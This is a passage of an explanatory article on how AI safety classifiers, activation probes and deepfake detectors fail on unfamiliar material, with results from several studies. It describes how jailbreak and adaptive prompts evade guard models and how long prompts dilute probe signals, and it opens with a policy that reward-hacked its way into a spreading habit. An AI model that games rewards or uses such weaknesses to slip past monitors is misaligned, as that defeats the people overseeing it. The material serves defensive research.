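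As with "Thought Process:", the policy learned an easy way to score higher. But Zhao and colleagues' judge plainly erred in accepting a kind of answer it should have rejected, whereas a goblin in a Nerdy response may well have been the playful style that OpenAI had asked for. The problem was that the habit spread beyond Nerdy responses. Better coverage in the reward model could have weakened its preference for creatures, but wouldn't have stopped some other rewarded habit from spreading in the same way. The reused examples worsened the problem by giving later models too much of the odd material, which is the opposite of a coverage gap.

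To fix the problem, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt not to mention them.

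## Safety classifiers facing material they were not trained on

A guard model can receive unfamiliar material when users write kinds of prompts that its maker never collected, or when an operator replaces the language model whose answers it checks. Attackers also search for prompts that it misses. Several studies have found large drops in performance on new material, but most changed more than one thing at once, so it is hard to tell how much of each drop comes from the training data.

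### How a guard model reaches a verdict

The maker of a safety classifier first writes a policy that lists the kinds of content to block. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that earlier open guard models mostly have between 9 and 14 categories, such as violence, fraud and self-harm. The maker then labels example prompts and responses under this policy and fine-tunes a language model to produce the right label. Meta trained Llama Guard on collected texts labeled by annotators. The Allen Institute for AI trained WildGuard mostly on synthetic prompts and responses labeled by GPT-4. PolyGuard's makers used a language model to translate collected examples into other languages.

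A guard model usually gives its verdict as a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn this into a probability using the scores *z* that the model gives the two words:

P(unsafe) = e^z_unsafe / (e^z_unsafe + e^z_safe)

If a classifier's score for "unsafe" is three points higher than its score for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 95%. The operator chooses a probability threshold and blocks anything above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful material but also blocks more harmless material, so operators usually choose one by measuring both kinds of error on a sample. If the real inputs differ from the sample, the same threshold can produce quite different error rates.

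### Confidence that depends on who wrote the response

A guard model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the clothes shop's output check classifies 1,000 answers. It is 96% confident in 800 of its verdicts, and 768 of those (96%) are right. It is 70% confident in the other 200, and 140 of those (70%) are right. The shop then switches to a different reader. The check is as confident as before, but now only 640 of the 800 verdicts (80%) and 110 of the 200 (55%) are right.

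The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* the total. The error is zero before the switch and 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 15.8% after it. If the shop skips human review whenever the check is at least 95% confident, it expects 4% of those verdicts to be wrong, but after the switch 20% are.

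Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from a guard called MD-Judge. Several of the guards were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts. Good classification did not ensure good calibration. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flags.)

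They then compared responses to such prompts from ten chat models. The table gives the calibration error of four guards in per cent.

| Response model | Descends from | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | Aegis Guard Permissive | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama | 10.5 | 27.4 | 23.6 | 17.0 |
| Vicuna | Llama | 28.0 | 20.5 | 26.2 | 11.2 |
| Orca 2 | Llama | 26.4 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 20.1 |
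| Koala | Llama | 27.4 | 36.5 | 32.1 | 37.3 |
| Zephyr | Mistral | 38.5 | 23.1 | 25.7 | 21.3 |
| OpenChat | Mistral | 40.3 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 25.4 |
| Starling | Mistral | 46.3 | 27.6 | 36.3 | 18.6 |
| Solar | Mistral | 49.4 | 31.0 | 28.3 | 15.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 23.0 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | 26.9 | 33.7 | 22.8 | 22.1 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on a single model's responses harms guards. The Llama Guard models were trained on Llama responses and the Aegis guards on Mistral responses, while WildGuard and two guards from the HarmBench project used a wider range. The first Llama Guard fits this explanation well, since its error was lowest on Llama 2 and highest on the four Mistral descendants. But Llama Guard 3 shows almost no such pattern, and Aegis Guard, despite being trained on Mistral responses, did worse on the Mistral descendants than on the others.

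The three guards with more varied training had lower average errors across the ten response models, at 19% to 20%, compared with 25% to 32% for the Llama Guard and Aegis models. But WildGuard's error ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%, and the two HarmBench guards had an advantage because their developers had validated them on this same set of responses. Some of the variation may also be noise, since both HarmBench guards had a perfect F1 score on Qwen's responses, which suggests that the set included few responses from Qwen.

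Another possible cause is that a guard partly classifies the prompt when it should be classifying the response. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 blank responses, which can't be harmful. The average probability it assigned to "safe" was 62.9% after a harmless prompt but only 16.4% after a harmful one. Such a guard would tend to mislabel a chat model's refusals of harmful requests as unsafe, even if it had been trained on refusals with similar wording.

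Recalibration helped only a little. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides both scores by a constant to make the guard less confident. It reduced Llama Guard's average calibration error on responses from 22.7% to 19.4%, but it doesn't change which label is more likely, so at a threshold of 50% the guard makes the same mistakes as before. A single constant also can't correct a guard whose confidence is about right for one model's responses and far too high for another's. Another method, which estimates a guard's bias from a blank input, helped most guards with prompts but raised MD-Judge's calibration error on responses from 11.4% to 33.3%.

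### Public prompts and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points between the two sets, and Young recommends considering it where an operator expects new kinds of attack.

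However, accuracy is misleading here because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that lets almost everything through will therefore score much worse on the new set, even if it detects the same share of harmful prompts in both. Flagging every prompt would have scored 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one.

Young's totals give estimated ranges for the results on harmful prompts alone, rather than exact figures, because they don't separate out the ten harmless new prompts.

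| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts detected | Harmful new prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
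| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The different mix of prompts accounts for most of ShieldGemma-9B's 28-point drop and possibly all of Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop. But the three best guards detected a far smaller share of the new harmful prompts. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is much too small to explain that decline.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small drop in performance is weak evidence that it generalises well, because it did worse on the public prompts than flagging everything would have. It flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so more than a third apparently produced no readable verdict. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Young thinks this happens because the model's maker built it from a general-purpose assistant.

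At least four explanations remain for the gap between the three best guards' scores on public and new prompts. Their developers may have trained them on some of the public prompts, which would inflate the public scores. The training data may have included prompts similar to the public ones but nothing like the new ones, an ordinary data mismatch. The new prompts may be harder, or the guards' policies may classify some of them differently than Young does. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination and that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

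The difficulty of the prompts probably explains some of the errors. The guards' average error rate was between 9% and 28% on categories from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, and about 55% on two other public collections of attacks. On five new categories it was between 77% and 97%. So even the public prompts varied widely in difficulty, and the guards did poorly on many of them although anyone could have used them for training. To separate the effects of mismatch and difficulty, a researcher could train a second guard on some of the new prompts and test both guards on the rest, much as Koh and colleagues did with their photographs of wheat.

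The instructions a guard receives with a prompt can also cause a mismatch. Young tested five guards with seven versions of the instructions, most of them written for other guards. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by one percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Changing a guard's standard instructions may make it less accurate, even on familiar prompts.

### Deepfake detectors and newer fakes

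The effect of time is easier to study with deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio of people) because researchers usually know which tool made each fake and when it came out. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained detectors of the same design on two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos. Version 2.0 contains different people and fakes from newer tools, which the researchers treat as about six months of progress.

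The table includes AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random fake video higher than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Fakes detected | Real videos accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 | Version 1.1 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | 90.2% | 64.2% | 95.8% |
| Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
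| Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | 94.5% | 97.8% | 75.8% |

The older detector missed more than a third of the newer fakes. A detector of the same design found 99.2% of them after training on version 2.0, so the fakes were detectable and data mismatch explains nearly all of the drop in detection. Young's study can't support the same conclusion about guard models because it has no equivalent of the second detector.

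Whether time caused the drop is less clear. The newer detector also did worse on the older videos, mostly because it classified a quarter of the real ones as fake. Better deepfake tools can't explain errors on real videos, so the two versions must differ in other ways, perhaps in the people or the recordings. About half of the fakes in version 2.0 were also made by animating a single photograph, and version 1.1 has no fakes of this kind. Part of the drop therefore reflects a new category of fake rather than gradual improvement in the existing ones.

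Richings and colleagues also tried updating the old detector with newer videos. With videos of only a few dozen people, this worked better than training a general image-recognition model, but with about 100 people or more, the general model was the better starting point. The old detector had particular trouble learning the new category, animated photographs. After training on half of version 2.0, its F1 score on that category was 61.7%, compared with 81.2% for the general model.

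A broader test uses AI-GenBench, which orders 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date. Researchers train a detector on all generators up to a certain date, test it on the next four, then move the date forward. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini et al., 2025) reports an average AUROC of 90.1% on the next four generators across four detector designs. Repeatedly compressing the training images, as happens to pictures on social media, raised the average to 93.3%. The test images had gone through similar processing, so some of the errors came from compression and not from new generators. The best design reached 97.1% with four passes through the training data instead of one. A detector can thus remain quite accurate for a while, although the paper cites earlier work in which performance fell significantly when generators switched to a new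 architecture.

The drops were much larger on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated online during 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) summarises the results. Open-source detectors lost 45% to 50% of their AUROC compared with academic benchmarks. Without further training, the best of them scored 0.56 on images, barely better than chance, and 0.63 on video. The best commercial detectors scored 0.90 on images and 0.79 on video. Training the open-source video detector on part of the collection raised its score to 0.82, so a large part of its loss came from its training data. The best image detector trained this way reached only 0.73. Either there were too few examples to train on or many of these images are hard to detect.

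### Detectors that keep learning

Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, and their study tests its product. BitMind runs an ongoing competition in which some participants produce fakes and others submit detectors. Participants earn more if their fakes fool the current detectors. BitMind then builds its own detector from the winning designs and the new data.

They tested three successive versions on the same set of recent images and videos.

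| Image detector | AUROC | Video detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | November 2025 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | January 2026 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | April 2026 | 0.936 |

Only the November versions were trained without any fakes from these generators. The later versions were trained on other fakes from the same generator families, so the table shows that new training data can repair a detector, but not that frequent updates better prepare it for the next generator. The detectors' designs also changed between versions, and Miyachi and Uys have not yet tested how much of the gain comes from newer data alone.

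The April versions were tested on fakes made more than two months later, over three weeks in June and July. The image detector caught 92.3% and the video detector 80.0%, with little change from week to week. These results are encouraging, but there is no matching figure for fakes made in April, so the rate of decay is unknown. The test also contained no real images or videos, so it did not measure false alarms.

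Operators often need to keep false alarms very rare. When Miyachi and Uys set the threshold so that the April detectors would wrongly flag only 1% of real items in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the detectors caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. A fixed threshold can also fail when a detector still ranks images well. On images from several tools that replace only part of a picture, the AUROC was about 0.98 or 0.99, yet the detector caught only about half of the fakes at the standard threshold of 50%. Nearly all of the fakes scored higher than the real images, but many still scored below 50%. An operator could fix much of this by lowering the threshold, but only after collecting labelled examples of such images.

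### Training data from a written constitution

Collecting training examples is slow, and for a new danger there may be none to collect. Developers can instead write rules for what the classifier should block and allow, then have a language model generate examples from them. Anthropic used this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The rules, called a constitution, list forbidden topics, such as buying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry.

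Sharma and colleagues use a language model without safety training to write questions about each topic and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless text from contractors, and use all of this data to train one classifier for prompts and one for responses. The response classifier estimates after every token whether the complete response will be harmful, so it can stop the model partway through. Developers could also use the same examples to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a larger model's internal activations.

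To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody found a single method that got the prototype to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable.

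A later version, with a constitution about chemical weapons, was far more practical. The protected model refused more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. These attempts included 5,681 based on techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

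The low rate of wrong refusals and the long human test therefore belong to different systems. Sharma and colleagues trained an improved classifier with the prototype's original constitution. It wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better on a sample of the recorded attacks, but people had designed those attacks against the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the improved classifier. The researchers also used their collection of automated attempts to set the later version's thresholds, so its result may look slightly better than it would on fresh attempts.

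The paper's other experiments support the idea that wider coverage helps. The classifiers generally became more robust with more training data and with more ways of transforming the examples. Larger classifiers were also more robust with the same data, so coverage isn't the only factor.

*HaloGuard 1.0*, from the company Astroware AI, applies the method to an open guard model for prompts, with a much broader constitution of 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model also writes harmless prompts on the same topic and with similar vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson has a harmless counterpart about how investigators recognise arson. The guard therefore can't succeed just by flagging alarming words. Of the 1.26 million prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden topic, and 17% are ordinary.

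The smaller of two versions of the classifier has 0.8 billion parameters and averaged an F1 score of 90.9% on seven benchmarks. The larger version averaged 92.1%, and the best other open classifier 87.0%. The smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. These are the developer's own results, and the writing style of the synthetic training prompts came partly from the published training portions of four of the seven benchmarks. This may have raised the scores, but it doesn't explain the whole lead, because the larger version beat the best rival by 6.4 points on an OpenAI benchmark that was not among the listed sources and trailed by 3.4 points on one of the four that were.

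Generated data can also have coverage gaps. An early version of HaloGuard's data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, so the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers then translated both kinds of prompt into 46 languages. They could correct this mistake because someone noticed it, but a constitution doesn't reveal which topics, languages or writing styles its writers never considered.

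A constitution also doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as harmful. The HaloGuard paper reviews 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors and concludes that most of the supposedly missed harmful prompts were mislabeled in the benchmark. The review judges these cases by HaloGuard's own constitution, so an operator with a stricter policy might agree with the benchmark's labels.

HaloGuard's training prompts are at most 1,200 tokens long. For longer inputs, its makers suggest dividing the text into overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. Each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless window had a 4.3% chance of triggering one, independently of the others, a harmless text of four windows would have a 16% chance of being flagged. Overlapping windows share text, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

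## A probe trained on short prompts and used on long ones

Checking every message with a guard model means running a second language model alongside the first. A probe takes far less computation because it uses numbers that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect misuse of Gemini, Google's main language model. The team trained nearly all of these probes only on short prompts, although users also send very long ones. Two common probe designs missed most of the harmful requests in long prompts.

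### What a probe reads and why it is cheap

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which carry information about the token and the text before it. Kramár and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of these probes score each token, pool the scores into one number for the whole prompt, and flag the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold.

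Gemini has to compute the activations anyway to answer the user, so the only extra work is running the small classifier. Running the classifier costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to check the prompt. Checking everything with a model as capable as the one answering could double the cost of the service.

Training the probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the activations for a collection of such prompts don't fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. They also wanted to train each design 100 times from different random starting points and to run an automated search through about 2,500 designs. They therefore accepted the data mismatch and looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long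 ones.

### How length hides a harmful request

Suppose a probe scores each token in a prompt and flags the prompt if the mean score is positive. A harmful request contains 20 tokens that score +5, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80) / 100 = +0.2, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt, the same request gives a mean of about −0.99, so the probe misses it. A harmless prompt would average −1, so a lower threshold would help only if the means of harmless prompts varied by less than about 0.01.

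In the formulas below, *n* is the number of tokens and xⱼ the activations for token *j*. Mean pooling uses one list of learned weights, *w*:

(1/n) · Σⱼ w · xⱼ

The other designs first pass the activations through a small neural network, which turns xⱼ into yⱼ. An attention probe then takes a weighted average:

Σₕ [ Σⱼ e^(qₕ · yⱼ) · (vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(qₕ · yⱼ) ]

Here vₕ · yⱼ is the token's score and e^(qₕ · yⱼ) is its weight. Each *h* is a head with its own learned *q* and *v*, and the probe sums the heads' results. Giving informative tokens more weight delays the dilution but doesn't stop it, because every additional token adds to the denominator.

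MultiMax, a design that Kramár and colleagues introduced, keeps only the highest score for each head:

Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Extra text can't lower a maximum, but each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm, as each extra window does with HaloGuard. The maximum of rolling means is a compromise that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced for probes. Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention. For each head, their version takes the weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

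maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼ · (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ ], with *j* running from t − 9 to t

where αⱼ is the token's attention weight. If the weights are equal, one stray token at +5 among nine at −1 gives only −0.4, while ten telling tokens in a row give +5 however long the prompt is. The drawback is that telling tokens scattered far apart would also give −0.4.

The table continues the example with one head. It assumes that the attention probe gives telling tokens 50 times the weight of other tokens, that the telling tokens are adjacent, and that each token in a harmless prompt has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a misleadingly high score.

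| Prompt length | Mean | Attention | Best ten-token window | Harmless prompts flagged by a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | +0.20 | +4.56 | +5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.88 | +2.03 | +5 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.99 | −0.45 | +5 | 9.5% |

If errors on different tokens were independent, a probe that takes the maximum score across all tokens would flag almost every harmless prompt at 900,000 tokens. In real text, errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the false positive rate would rise more slowly with length.

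### Which data went where

Kramár and colleagues divided their prompts into training data, validation data for choosing the threshold and the best of the 100 training runs, and test data for the final results. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | yes | yes | yes |
| Short, harmless but about cybersecurity | yes | no | yes |
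| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn, harmless but about cybersecurity | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long, ordinary | no | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Prompts designed to evade detection (two sets) | no | no | yes |

Even the kinds of prompts that appear in all three columns differed from column to column. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. The validation set used only prompts unrelated to coding, and the test set used only coding prompts.

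An operator has to set a probe's threshold before new kinds of traffic arrive, so the researchers did not choose theirs on the test prompts. Doing so would have measured how well a probe can perform after someone has tuned the threshold to those prompts. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error. Because real attacks are rare, one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

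The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each was a shorter request with public code added, so they test extreme length more than the variety of long documents that people send.

### Results on short, long and multi-turn prompts

The first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmless prompts that each method flagged, and the last three show the percentage of attacks that it missed. The harmless multi-turn conversations were all about cybersecurity.

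| Method | False alarms: short | Long | Multi-turn | Missed attacks: short | Long | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 1.05 | 0.5 | 8.20 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 75.41 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.28 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 3.28 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7 | 1.23 | 11.48 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
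| Automated search | 0.1 | 1.72 | 6.56 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 32.05 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 4.92 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.67 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

The two attention rows separate the effect of the training data from the difficulty of the prompts. With long prompts in its training data, the attention probe missed 1.34% of long attacks instead of 87.88%, so the attacks were detectable. But the maximum of rolling means missed only 3.03% without any long training data. The failure therefore needed both short training prompts and a pooling rule that dilutes the signal, and changing either one largely fixed it. (The paper also states that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but its own results show the opposite problem.)

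MultiMax caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 7.76% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. The moving average comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, who had found that mean pooling did worse on long inputs. It updates a running score at each token and keeps the highest value:

new average = 0.5 · (token's score) + 0.5 · (old average)

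The probe gives half the weight to a single token, so if that token has a stray score of +5 and all the others score −1, the overall score is +2. This may explain many of the probe's false alarms on long prompts.

The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It independently arrived at designs much like MultiMax. However, its scoring included some long prompts, so its result is weaker evidence of generalisation from short ones. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling means.

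No pooling rule handled multi-turn attacks well. The three designs that handled length best overall still missed between 26% and 32% of them, and the moving average caught most of them only by also flagging three-quarters of the harmless conversations. Recognising an attack that develops over several turns may require combining information from all of them, which a ten-token window can't do directly. By the paper's count, the training data also included only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones. The figures for harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from just 61 conversations and are imprecise.

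A single overall score can hide the failure on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also calculated results with missed attacks given a fifth of the weight they had in the main results, and chose new thresholds for that weighting. The attention probe then missed 92.21% of long attacks, yet its overall error was 0.94%, almost as low as the rolling means' 0.88% and lower than Flash's 1.32%. With the main weights, Flash had a lower error than any of the probes.

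### Why architecture alone was not enough

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data to generalise broadly. In their main results, most of the support for the claim about data comes from the attention probe trained on long prompts. The results include no probe trained without the multi-turn examples, so the benefit of those examples is unknown.

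*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tests the effect of the data more directly. It studies probes for prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads contains instructions from someone other than its user. In the usual test data, injections occur at predictable points and make the text longer. A classifier given only positions and lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The researchers then added harmless training examples that matched the attacks in position or formatting. With the same type of probe, the median share of injection-free conversations flagged fell from 59% to 17%. In applications absent from the training data, it fell from 39% to 6%, but the probe also caught only 58% of plainly worded injections there at the standard threshold, down from 89%.

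Length can also change the activations themselves, and better pooling of the scores may not correct this. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a detector that compares a prompt's final activations with those of 100 labelled examples. With short examples, its AUROC for harmful content was 0.742 on short prompts and 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, little better than guessing. Using longer examples raised the AUROC on long prompts to 0.722, and also reading the activations at every 256th token raised it to 0.828. The mismatch in length therefore accounted for more of the loss than the pooling. Guard models that read text instead of activations also struggle with length. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, found that the share of harmful passages detected fell by about 50 percentage points on average as length increased from 250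 to 32,000 words, mostly because of dilution.

The best pooling rule depends on what the probe has to find. When Ronchetti used the same method to check whether an answer agreed with a long source document, reading at intervals lowered the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562, because most of the readings came before the answer, which was at the end. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect conversations with serious real-world consequences, where the evidence is often spread across the whole text. Mean and attention pooling generally worked better for this than a maximum or rolling means. They also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from deployment improved a probe trained on synthetic data, so an operator may not need to collect a large new dataset.

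### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A probe that wrongly flags 1.23% of ordinary long prompts would block too many for most services. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe with a language model in a cascade that uses two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a final decision.

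The cascade had its lowest error when Flash checked about 8% of prompts, and that error was lower than either the probe or Flash achieved alone. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. These figures probably describe different settings. Cunningham and colleagues write the cost of a cascade as

c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the probe, c₂ the cost of the language model and *f* the share of prompts that reach it. With a nearly free probe, checking 8% of prompts costs about one-twelfth as much as checking them all, and a cost of one-fiftieth corresponds to about 2%. Both figures could also describe one setting if the uncertain prompts were much shorter than average. The advantage over Flash is itself uncertain, because the error bars overlap and the researchers found the best setting by comparing results on the test data.

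Screening prompts with a probe that uses little compute can improve on using a much larger model alone, because the two make different mistakes. Suppose Flash would wrongly flag 70 of 10,000 harmless prompts, but the probe confidently accepts 60 of those 70. Flash never receives those 60, so it can't flag them. This helps only if the probe accepts few of the attacks that Flash would have caught.

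A length mismatch can break that condition. In the earlier example, mean pooling gave a harmful 10,000-token prompt a score of −0.99, almost the same score as a harmless prompt. A cascade built on that probe would accept the prompt with high confidence and not pass it to the language model, so the language model could not correct the mistake.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement, in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

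### Deliberate attacks remain unsolved

Google has used the findings in its deployed probes, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. On the harder of their two sets of prompts designed to evade detection, the rolling-means probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. One MultiMax variant missed only 3.94%, but it flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts.

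Neither set was represented in the training data, which may explain some of these misses. Adding more examples could reduce them, but an attacker can then look for prompts that the new data doesn't cover. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a cascade also gives the attacker a weaker target, because a prompt that the probe confidently accepts never reaches the stronger model.

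## Retrievers that rank machine-written text higher

A retriever can favour a document because of how it is written, even when another document answers the question equally well. Researchers tested retrievers on human-written texts mixed with machine-written versions of the same texts, and several popular retrievers tended to rank the machine-written versions first. These retrievers were trained on human judgements of relevance, which mostly date from before machine-written text was common online.

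### How a dense retriever learns

A dense retriever is one that compares embeddings, which a neural network called an encoder produces. The relevance score is usually the dot product of the question's embedding and the document's:

s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

Most encoders start out as language models such as Google's BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. Developers then train them with a contrastive loss. For a question *q* with a relevant passage d⁺, it is

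−log [ e^s(q, d⁺) / Σⱼ e^s(q, dⱼ) ]

where the sum covers d⁺ and a set of other passages, called negatives. If d⁺ scores 3 and two negatives score 1 each, the fraction is 79% and the loss is 0.24. If one of the negatives also scored 3, the fraction would fall to 47% and the loss would rise to 0.76. Training therefore concentrates on negatives that score nearly as high as the relevant passage.

Some negatives are passages relevant to other questions in the same training batch. Others are hard negatives, which a search returned for the question but nobody marked as relevant. Nobody has judged most of these, so a few probably do answer the question.

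The usual training set is MS MARCO, which Microsoft released in 2016. It contains real search-engine questions and web passages, with labels on the passages that people used to answer each question. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) describe training on it as the de facto standard for high performance.

### Human texts and their machine rewrites

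Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) discovered the preference for machine-written text and named it source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts from the SciFact collection and 109,739 Wikipedia texts from the NQ320K collection. Llama 2 did not receive the questions, so it could not tailor the rewrites to them. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was the rewrite. They judged the two versions equally relevant in all of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs. The retrievers also performed about as well when searching only rewrites as when searching only human texts.

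Dai and colleagues then mixed the two versions and scored each ranking twice, first counting only the human texts as correct and then only the rewrites. If *H* and *M* are the two scores, the bias is

Relative Δ = (H − M) / (½ · (H + M)) × 100%

A negative value means the rewrites ranked higher. For example, a retriever called ANCE ranked a correct human text first for 15.3% of the SciFact questions and a correct rewrite first for 24.7%, which gives −47.0%. About 62% of ANCE's correct first results were therefore rewrites.

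| Retriever | SciFact, first result | SciFact, top five | NQ320K, first result | NQ320K, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +23.9 | +6.8 | +16.5 | +8.1 |
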